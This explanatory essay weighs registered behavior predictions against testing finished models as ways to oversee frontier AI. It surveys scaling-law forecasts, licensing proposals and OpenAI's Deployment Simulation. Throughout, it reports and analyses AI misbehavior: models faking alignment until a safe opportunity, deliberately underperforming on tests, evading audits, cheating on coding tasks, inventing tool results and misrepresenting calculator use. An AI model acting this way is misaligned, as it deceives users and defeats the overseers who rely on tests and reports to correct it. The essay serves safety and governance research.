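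Marin then tried a larger model with a different design. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a predicted loss of 2.252 for this 129-billion-parameter model. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result was within 1% of the prediction. This is impressive, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computing power rises, and a 1% gap in loss can represent a large difference in computing power.

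Marin's biggest model so far has 535 billion parameters. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin had publicly predicted the model's final score on Paloma, which measures how well a model predicts text from many sources, by September 2, 2026, some weeks into the run. Anyone can compare that prediction with the finished model's score. Pretraining ended on November 5, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks an update to the mix of training data partway through. A change like this can undermine a forecast unless the forecaster allowed for it in advance.

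Marin shows that a developer can register predictions for a large, expensive run without much trouble. It is weaker evidence that frontier companies would do so, because Marin already publishes nearly everything about its models. A company that announced its expected loss before training might reveal something about the size of its next model to competitors.

### From loss to abilities

Researchers have been less consistently successful at predicting what a model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or followed no clear trend. Results also depended on the experimental setup. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell irregularly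 in one study but followed a clean curve in another.

Part of the reason is how researchers score multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows the calculation from a model's raw probabilities to its final score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science test, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the researchers considered only the answers on offer, that share fell to about 40%, and converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship further.

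To predict a model's score, a forecaster must predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change, as well as that of the correct answer. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 40%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 10% to 50%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the correct answer has become more likely.

Other results are more encouraging. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts a model's loss on a particular task, then uses that to predict its score. The small models it uses need only 1% of the computing power of the models it predicts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the intermediate step and relates accuracy directly to the training budget. It finds that a simple two-parameter curve works well for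 models of up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training data to model size stays fixed.

Another method uses the content of the training data. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) estimates whether a model will remember a fact by using a score based on model size and how often the fact's two parts, such as a company and the city of its headquarters, appear together and separately in the data. The score accounted for at least 84% of the variation in accuracy in each of four models. However, the researchers fitted the relationship using the models' actual accuracy, so the result shows that useful information exists before training but is weaker evidence than a successful registered forecast would be.

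The low error rates in some studies depend on information that a developer would not have before training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of about 2 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But its method predicts a model's later accuracy from the model's accuracy so far, so it would help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

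By October 2026, researchers better understood what limits forecasts from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. No curve was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but 256 combinations gave an accurate one. Small errors still compound when researchers extend the curve to much larger models. The paper also relies on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities. This evidence is useful for comparing designs, but a forecaster who correctly predicts a record low loss still has to work out which new abilities will come with it.

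### Capability and values

These forecasts all concern capability, or the loss that underlies it. None predicts whether a model will deceive its users, follow restrictions or give the same answers when it thinks nobody is watching. Marin's Delphi models could hardly have tested such predictions, because they had no post-training or safety training.

GPT-4's exam scores seem to have depended unusually little on its post-training. OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions it tested. Forecasters could therefore largely ignore post-training when predicting those scores, but they have to account for it when predicting a model's values, because developers use post-training to shape them.

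Even capability has become harder to predict from pretraining alone. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar amounts of pretraining can differ greatly after post-training. It therefore estimates the upper range of scores models can reach with a given amount of computing power, rather than the score of any particular model. A developer predicting its next model's honesty would need a method that accounts for post-training, and GPT-4's scaling curves do not provide one.

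## The case for making prediction a condition of training or release

Under voluntary registration, a developer that predicts badly can publish its poor score, explain what went wrong and start training a larger model the next day. Supporters of a stricter rule would not let a developer release a model, continue training it or build a bigger one until the developer had shown that it could predict how the model behaves.

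Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that people in machine learning have grown used to deploying powerful systems they do not understand, and that no other industry would treat this as normal. The public might therefore accept a rule that developers must understand their models more easily than most other restrictions. A regulator would need some way to check that understanding, and prediction is a natural candidate.

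### Predicting a model one token at a time

The most demanding proposal came from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, in 2023. He wanted developers to predict, without running the model, the probability it would assign to every possible next token after each of a few hundred varied prompts supplied by the government. To use invented figures, after the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", a model might give 12% to "unlocked", 8% to "achieved" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

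The developer would not have to be exactly right. Turner proposed a fixed error allowance, averaged over the prompts. If the regulator graded only the model's most likely token for each prompt, the rule would look something like this:

(1/N) × Σ |log p̂ᵢ − log pᵢ| ≤ ε

Here N is the number of prompts, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the token for prompt i, p̂ᵢ is the developer's prediction of that probability, and ε is the allowance. If the model gives a token 40% and the developer predicted 30%, the error is about 0.29. If the developer predicted 4%, the error is about 2.3. Predicting 1% for a token the model gives 10% produces the same error, because the error depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Since the errors are averaged, a developer could do badly on a few prompts and still pass. Turner therefore suggested giving more weight to the prompts that matter most,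 such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent.

Each attempt would use new prompts, so a developer could not memorize the answers. Developers could get help from other AI systems, but only from ones whose outputs they could predict to the same standard. Otherwise a developer could train a similar model and copy its probabilities.

Turner also suggested that developers might have to pass the test at regular checkpoints during training before they could continue, which would make them less likely to train a dangerous model without realizing it. At each checkpoint the developer can study the existing model, which isn't possible when making a prediction before training. However, Turner imagined developers earning permission to train larger models by predicting the previous ones, so the test would still affect which models they could train.

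Turner thought that anyone who could predict a model this precisely would probably have to understand it. Developers currently face no penalty for making a model less predictable, but the rule would make such a model harder to get approved. Funding research on how models work might then become the easiest way to make money. A developer could not avoid the test by saying that it had only slightly fine-tuned an approved model, because if it understood the change, it should be able to predict the new model too. This seems one of the better arguments for the proposal, since training on a narrow set of insecure code can change a model's behavior broadly.

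The main practical problem is that the test may be impossible to pass. Turner doubted that anyone could pass it, even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, without serious effort and a solution to superposition (a network representing more concepts than it has neurons, which makes it hard to interpret). Marin's largest model has about 85,000 times as many parameters. Turner welcomed the prospect of a long halt to frontier training but worried that it could last too long, and did not lobby for the rule as it stood.

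One way to soften the rule is to start with a generous error allowance and reduce it over time. Another is to require coarser predictions, such as which algorithm the model will use in a coding task, but Turner thought this would be far too easy. Predictions about values and behavior, such as how often a model will admit its mistakes, are also much coarser than token probabilities. The proposal needs a test that developers have some hope of passing, but only if they understand the model, and Turner did not identify one.

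Read literally, a rule that makes release depend on accurate prediction would let a developer release a model that it correctly predicts will do harm. A regulator would therefore need a separate standard for acceptable behavior, whatever kind of prediction it required.

### Chan's licensing procedure

Chan's version would require much less of developers. Chan imagines a licensing regime in which developers of certain high-risk models need a regulator's approval before release. To get it, a developer would take a prediction evaluation, predicting yes or no whether its model will succeed at each of the regulator's new tests. Either the developer or the regulator could then run the tests, but if the developer ran them, the regulator would have to ensure that the developer didn't adjust the results to fit its predictions.

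Chan suggests three possible responses if the developer predicts little better than chance. The regulator could ask for more extensive evaluations, attach conditions to the release (such as closer monitoring), or block release or further training until the developer meets some requirement, such as doing well on a later prediction test. The severity of the response would depend on how much harm the model could do. Chan does not argue that any of these responses is justified yet, and calls for research on when they would be.

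Predictions are hard to score. If a model passes 90% of the tests, a developer can be right 90% of the time by always predicting a pass, so accuracy above 50% means little unless the regulator includes enough tests that the model might fail. Overestimating a model's safety may also cause more harm than underestimating it, which suggests penalizing overestimates more heavily. But if the penalty for missing a dangerous failure is three times the penalty for a false alarm, a developer that wants to minimize its expected penalty should predict failure whenever it thinks failure is more than 25% likely. The developer would then look cautious without understanding its model any better. Chan suggests that the regulator could also judge the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalize developers that consistently overestimate danger across several tests.

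Chan also gives a good reason to doubt that requiring predictions is worthwhile. The regulator has to build and run the extra tests in any case, and if the model behaves safely on all of them, perhaps the developer is justified in calling it safe, even if some of the results surprised the developer. The best reply is that a developer who wrongly expected a model to fail a test has misunderstood something, and the same misunderstanding could lead it to miss a danger elsewhere. It is hard to say whether this information is worth the trouble without trying the requirement.

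Prediction scores might also be nearly the same for every developer. If every developer predicts badly, researchers would want to know, but they could find out without testing each one, and a regulator that required good predictions would in effect ban the models. Chan recommends that developers first run low-stakes tests internally, varying the predictors' time, information and computing power. Regulators may lack the expertise and resources to run such tests themselves.

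### Requiring developers to justify their assumptions

A regulator could instead ask a developer to defend its reasoning. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should publish a list of the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Under their proposal, regulators would halt development if the evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger or the developer could not adequately justify its assumptions. Both authors were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI.

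Several of these assumptions are about models that nobody has trained yet. According to Barnett and Thiergart, developers try to identify the simpler abilities, or "precursors", that a model would acquire before a dangerous one, then test current models for them and plan to stop if one appears. This works only if a model cannot acquire the dangerous ability without first acquiring the precursor, and if the gap between the two is large enough for someone to notice the precursor in time.

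A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart say that, in general, nobody can rigorously justify assuming that a precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one, or predict how large the gap between them will be. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels rely on a similar assumption, since they are meant to trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, a developer that uses early-warning thresholds depends on a prediction about how abilities develop, even if it never states that prediction.

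Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about evaluating the risk of misuse by people than the risk of AI systems acting on their own. Evaluators can judge whether criminals could misuse a model by consulting experts on what criminals do and testing the model with fewer restrictions than the public will face. But they would have to find something close to the true limit of the model's abilities to judge whether it could cause harm by itself. The model might use methods that no human has considered or deliberately underperform on the tests. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how a developer could currently justify claiming to have found this limit.

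They also want evaluators' forecasts to be accurate, and suggest that a good track record could provide some confidence. No such record existed when they wrote, and they worry that dangerous models may arrive before there have been enough generations of models to build one. This seems a strong argument for registering predictions soon, because a developer cannot make honest predictions about models it has already tested. But the lack of a track record also counts against making good prediction a legal condition immediately, since a regulator would have little evidence for setting a pass mark.

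Unlike a prediction score, a written justification can cover dangers that nobody can safely test. But a confident expert can write a persuasive justification that turns out to be wrong, whereas a specific prediction can be publicly disproved. Barnett and Thiergart's standard would also be very hard to meet. They want development of high-risk systems to stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they say that developers cannot currently justify many of those assumptions well.

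### The cases that nobody can test

The main objection to prediction tests is that the most important predictions may be impossible to check, because evaluators can score only predictions about situations they can create. Hubinger argued that being able to predict a model's behavior in ordinary tests does not necessarily help with the rare situations where the model could do catastrophic harm.

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) illustrates this with an example it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has publicly found. Suppose a model behaves well unless it sees those primes. Evaluators can't show them to the model because they don't know them, but the model could easily recognize them by multiplying them together. The paper's general point is that it is often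 easier to check something than to produce it, so a cautious model could assume it is being tested until it sees evidence that no evaluator could fake.

Turner did not think that training would plausibly produce a model with this particular trigger, and knew that the example was not meant to be realistic. Hubinger then gave another example, in which developers train a superintelligent AI to predict text from the web. The AI has some unrelated goal, but it predicts text extremely well because doing so helps it survive until it can pursue that goal. A developer who has to predict the AI's outputs does not need to know anything about the hidden goal, because on every test prompt the AI behaves like a nearly perfect text predictor. The developer's best strategy is to become very good at predicting web text. A developer who passes has learned how the AI behaves while it is pretending, but will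 not expect what it does when it sees a good opportunity to act against its developers.

A successful prediction here is just as likely if the AI is deceptive as if it is honest. By Bayes's rule, someone who started with a 10% probability that the AI was deceptive should still believe 10% after hundreds of successful predictions on prompts of the same kind.

Turner replied that a language model is only roughly a predictor of web text, so its exact probabilities might reveal something about what it is doing internally, although he was unsure how much. He also argued that having to predict those probabilities very precisely might force someone to learn about the model itself. He conceded that many different internal processes could produce probabilities within the error allowance, and that 200 prompts might not be enough to distinguish them.

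Turner also objected that developers would have to make predictions about smaller models first, and about each model repeatedly during training, rather than starting with a finished superintelligence. This could help if deceptive goals develop gradually and leave signs, but much less if a model learned to hide such goals before anyone knew what signs to look for.

Another suggestion was to have developers predict what happens when someone changes the model's internal activity. An evaluator might switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between parts of a text, or insert activity recorded while the model was processing another prompt. Knowledge of web text would help little with these predictions. This suggestion is probably Turner's strongest reply, because the developer would have to know something about what produces the behavior inside the model. Even a correct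 prediction would not guarantee that the developer had found the part that matters in the rare dangerous case.

Turner had presented passing the test as sufficient for deploying a powerful model. After the exchange, Turner agreed with Hubinger that it was not, and revised the proposal in June 2023 to make prediction one test among many. By then Turner thought governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely anyway.

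In March 2024, Turner withdrew support for the proposal altogether, explaining that they no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might develop a goal of its own and behave well during training so that its developers do not change it. If deceptive alignment is very unlikely, there is less need for an extremely strict test. But Hubinger's main objection is also weaker in that case, because a model's behavior in tests is a better guide to its behavior in new situations.

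Since then, evaluation awareness has become common in frontier models such as Claude Mythos 5.2. That makes one part of Hubinger's story more plausible, but a model can recognize a test without having a secret goal.

Prediction tests look most useful for failures that do not involve deception. Emergent misalignment, for example, shows up when researchers ask a model ordinary questions, so a developer could predict how often it will occur and then check. If a developer cannot predict failures like these, a regulator has good reason for caution. Successful predictions are worthwhile evidence of the developer's understanding, but they do not rule out a model that behaves well only until it can safely stop.

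### Judging whether developers understand what they built

Hubinger proposes instead to evaluate what a developer understands about its model, including what sort of model it is and why training produced it. Detecting deception in a finished model means outwitting a capable system that is trying to avoid detection. Preventing deception from developing during training might be easier, because the model may not yet be a capable adversary.

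In earlier work, Hubinger called an explanation of this kind a "training story". It has two parts. The training goal describes how the developer hopes the model will work internally, and the training rationale explains why the planned training should produce such a model. Suppose a developer wants a model to admit its mistakes. The training goal might be a model that reports errors because it keeps track of what the user needs to know, rather than one that reports them only when it suspects someone will check. Both models could admit 95% of their mistakes in tests, so a prediction of that rate would not distinguish them. A registration that included a training story would commit the developer to a claim about why the model admits mistakes, as well as how often.

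Hubinger wants any test of understanding to become stricter as models become more capable, and to accept explanations produced by any reliable method. Above all, the test should require developers to understand enough to catch the dangerous failures. Nobody has clearly designed such a test yet. Causal scrubbing checks an explanation of how a network produces a behavior by replacing the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, but Hubinger points out that a developer could pass by claiming that every part is relevant. The auditing game tests whether researchers' tools can tell different models apart, but not whether the researchers understand a particular model.

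Hubinger also suggested asking developers to fix a failure only by removing training data. Success would show that the developer knew what the model had learned from that data. But retraining a frontier model each time would be far too expensive, so researchers would need a cheaper approximation. Hubinger thought that if AI develops slowly enough, it might be acceptable to require developers to explain every failure after it happened. That would be easier than predicting failures, but it would rely on the early ones being survivable, and the explanations would be open to the hindsight problem that registration is meant to solve.

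Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that testing a model's values is much harder than testing its abilities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could answer questions about biological weapons. The evaluator can train it on some of the questions and test it on others. To keep hiding its ability, the model would have to interfere with its own training, which Hubinger thinks would be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability. But this method shows what a model can do when trained to do it, not what it would otherwise choose to do. Hubinger could not say what an evaluator would need to assume for tests of understanding, and put question marks in place of the key assumption.

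Hubinger nevertheless sketches a rule for training that depends on prediction. Developers would use capability tests on existing models to predict what the next one could do. If it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, they could train it. If it might be able to, they would also extrapolate from alignment tests, and could not train any larger models unless they were confident that the next one would not try. Hubinger offers this only as a simplified example, and thought in 2023 that existing models were mostly too weak for their values to matter much. That view is less reassuring now that GPT-6 Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level of cyber capability.

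The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the underlying difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to reject opportunities to do catastrophic harm, but cannot safely give it such an opportunity to see what happens. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, breaks the problem into four steps. Developers would:

- train the AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue;
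- make sure that it is not faking good behavior in those situations;
- study how its behavior generalizes until they can justifiably expect it to follow instructions in dangerous situations too;
- give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Registered predictions would be most useful for the third step. Developers could study how behavior changes from one safe situation to another, for example when a model gains access to new tools, and see whether their forecasts improve. Carlsmith thinks this would be much easier if the model were not trying to hide anything, so the second step matters a great deal. If a model is faking, a developer may become very good at predicting only the faked behavior. Carlsmith says the first three steps all involve deep challenges, and hesitates to call the four steps a plan.

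### What the 2026 proposals would require

None of the three main frontier AI bills before the US Congress appears to make prediction a condition of training. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and describes powers to test, approve and block models, but it describes no duty for developers to register predictions of how a model's values or behavior will generalize.

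Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the regime Chan imagined, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could add Chan's prediction test to that process fairly easily. The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the version introduced in July included model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with requirements that varied by developer size. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

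The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. The Act would also let a government body require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. A company would have to forecast capabilities to know whether its next training run would exceed its limit, but it could comply without knowing whether the resulting model would be honest.

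Campaigners for strict regulation have also mostly asked for measures other than prediction. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and protection for stronger state laws, but not for predictions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, beginning with risk assessments. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to complete an assessment every time they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally. The government could also block training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

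A risk assessment made when training begins has to include some expectation about the finished model. But a company could satisfy a requirement for one by calling the risk "low", without naming a test or a result that would prove it wrong. For the assessment to count as a registration, a law would have to require specific predictions about the model's behavior and a later report on their accuracy. This would be a fairly small addition to Amodei's plan, though making permission to train depend on that accuracy would be a much larger one.

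*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. This would also make progress conditional, but on safeguards rather than on how well a developer can predict its model.

Both companies have shown that they can delay training voluntarily. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment, and Deutscher reports that OpenAI took a similar step. Amodei still does not think anyone should rely on self-regulation alone, because a single company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. The same reasoning applies to registration, since the developers whose predictions most need checking may not be the ones most willing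 to publish them.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Jason Abaluck (2026), proposes making forecasts a condition of training. A government or other outside agency, rather than the developer, would produce the forecasts by running AI evaluators that can read the code, training runs and research notes at every frontier lab. The evaluators would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Large developers would need authorization for training runs and deployments above a certain level of forecast risk, and a pause would end once the forecast risk had fallen for long enough.

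Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract in a prediction market. One example is the probability that access to a future GPT-7 will contribute substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI deploys the model before June 2028 without certain biological safeguards. Nobody can wait for such disasters to learn whether the evaluators are accurate, so Abaluck would first test them on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark scores and smaller security incidents. Hubinger's objection applies here too, because an evaluator could predict benchmark scores very well and still miss the circumstances in which a model would cause a catastrophe.

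## The case for testing the finished model instead

Researchers who would rather test the finished model accept that good predictions would be useful, but doubt that anyone will learn to make them reliably soon enough. They also think a developer can do without predictions as long as it notices when training has gone wrong and can try again.

### Catching misalignment and retraining

Anthropic set out this view in its 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*. The title refers to the bumpers that cover the gutters in bowling, so that a child's first throw, which would probably have ended in the gutter, still hits some pins. The essay is about early AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, and it accepts that ordinary training could leave such a system misaligned.

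Under this approach, a developer fine-tunes a base model in the usual way and audits it several times during the process. The auditors might examine the model's internal activity or try to provoke bad behavior. If they find a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, returns to an earlier point in fine-tuning, changes something and trains again. Once the auditors stop finding problems, the developer releases the model gradually, monitors it, and retrains it if problems appear in use.

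Testing the finished model can work even if no single audit is reliable. To escape detection, a misaligned model would have to keep its intentions out of both its internal activity and its written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities to do harm from staged ones. The essay's author expects that no such model could evade half a dozen well-built safeguards at once.

The argument against relying on prediction is largely about time. Understanding alignment well enough to know whether a given attempt will succeed could take many years, and developers are unlikely to wait because they are competing. The essay says alignment work will therefore probably look more like today's machine learning, which involves a lot of trial and error, than like aerospace engineering. In a small example it gives from Anthropic's work, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was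 cheating on coding tasks, and changes to its fine-tuning partly solved the problem. Anthropic could make this correction whether or not anyone had foreseen the cheating.

Chan, who proposed prediction evaluations, concedes that running a wider range of tests without predictions might be just as useful. Chan also notes that test results can be extremely sensitive to how evaluators set up the test. A developer that understands its model might therefore still predict badly because it misunderstood the test. Chan leaves open how a developer with a fixed budget should divide its effort between predictions and tests.

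### When a passed test stops being reassuring

Retraining until a model passes has an obvious danger, which is that the developer may end up with a model that is good at passing. Suppose a share m of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audits miss a misaligned model with probability q but never reject an aligned one. Then:

P(misaligned | passes) = mq / (mq + 1 − m)

If half of all attempts go wrong and the audits miss 1% of misaligned models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of attempts go wrong, the chance is about 50% with the same audits. The developer doesn't know what share of attempts go wrong, but its number of failures is some evidence. On average, it would need about two attempts to get a pass in the first case and about 50 in the second. A pass after dozens of failures should therefore be much less reassuring than a pass on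 the first or second try. Outsiders can take this into account only if the developer publishes the number of failures.

The calculation is also somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the audits stay equally good. A change that removes one warning sign might only teach the model to hide it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent and varied audits could perhaps repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three audits could be unlucky after a handful of rounds.

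The essay describes other limits too. Auditors often cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate pattern of bad behavior, and each time developers return the model to an earlier point in training, they may waste a lot of expensive work. The author also expects the approach to start failing once systems reason much better than people do. To check the audits, researchers can build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If it passes, the developer has found a gap, but catching it is only indirect evidence that the audits work, because researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

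### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Evaluators usually choose prompts that are difficult or likely to provoke a failure. Such prompts help find problems but do not show how often ordinary users will encounter them. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations using an unreleased model, is meant to estimate that frequency. It is the best evidence so far that tests of a finished model can predict its behavior in use.

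Williams and colleagues drew the conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. Another model graded the new model's replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looked for new kinds.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly concern ordinary chat.

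For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered predictions for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background, but one covers reasoning in which the model mentions that it is being tested.

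Deployment Simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made up of real prompts that had previously caused failures. OpenAI already used these tests in its system cards and launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the content categories. Across three model releases, the rate of misbehavior in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Deployment Simulation got all four of the GPT-5.4 cases right, but the researchers worked out its predictions for the other nine after the fact.

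Predicting the exact rate was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so half the forecasts were at least that far off. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but not to tell whether a new model is 20% more likely than the last to mislead its users.

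The worst errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, was 11 per 100,000, so assuming no change would have given a much closer forecast.

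### The trouble with beating "no change"

Assuming no change turned out to be a hard baseline to beat across all 20 categories. The researchers scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the actual results would be if the forecast were right:

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies sampled after release, and K is the number that contained the behavior. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

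The results for individual categories are more encouraging than the average. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast 198.2, which is close for a rate that had more than tripled. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127.2 when the rate had risen from 267.7 to 322.3. These two results nearly cancel out in the total, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Measured by the ratio between forecast and outcome, the simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves very differently from its predecessor, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

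The researchers changed their forecasts once and later corrected two errors in the comparison. They published the results for all three versions:

| Version | Timing | Better than assuming no change | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registration | March 6, 2026, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised registration | April 20, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
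| Corrected analysis | After the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Each p-value is the probability of an average score at least this favorable to the simulation if it had no real advantage. In the revised version, the simulation looked clearly better than Challenging Prompts. The researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and a copying error in one of the previous model's rates. Both errors had made their own method look better. They say the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as a confirmed result, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. This shows the value of registration, because readers can see exactly how the apparent success shrank.

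Much of the error may be fixable. To find its source, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, where any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They found that the worst errors came mainly from mismatches between the simulated conditions and the real product, rather than from changes in what users were asking. A perfect copy of the product's conditions would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

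### Tests that do not look like tests

Deployment Simulation also largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation, it labeled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Reasoning about how someone might be overseeing the model appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with about 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating.

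These figures support testing over prediction in one respect. A developer that predicts a model's score on an obvious test may be predicting only how the model acts when watched. Replaying a conversation gives the developer a better idea of what users will see.

Replaying the work of coding agents is harder, because an agent may use tools hundreds of times and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, when a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. OpenAI later used a simulation of more than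 54,000 internal coding tasks in its safety assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders usually cannot replay a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. With WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, modestly better than chance. An auditor could therefore get a rough idea of a model's conduct without the developer's help, though graders who could not see the model's private reasoning were somewhat worse at judging dishonesty.

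Deployment Simulation is poorly suited to detecting very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations, yet it could still be catastrophic. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to other tests, including deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

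### A forecast made after training

The simulation predicted the tripled rate of invented tool results almost exactly, but its prediction was based on the behavior of a model that OpenAI had already trained. Outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI expected the training to make this form of dishonesty three times as common or was surprised by the increase.

Even the March 6 forecasts came after training, so they test how well measurements of a finished model carry over to real use. OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's programming scores used only information from before training. A developer could do well at one kind of forecast and badly at the other.

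Supporters of testing might reply that users care about how a model behaves, not whether its developer predicted it. This seems right for ordinary misbehavior in chat. If a developer can measure how often the misbehavior occurs before release and fix it when the rate is too high, a failed prediction from six months earlier adds little to what the developer knows about that model. A failed prediction matters more for behavior that the developer cannot safely or realistically test, because the developer then has to rely on its understanding of what training does.

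### The model that kept trying

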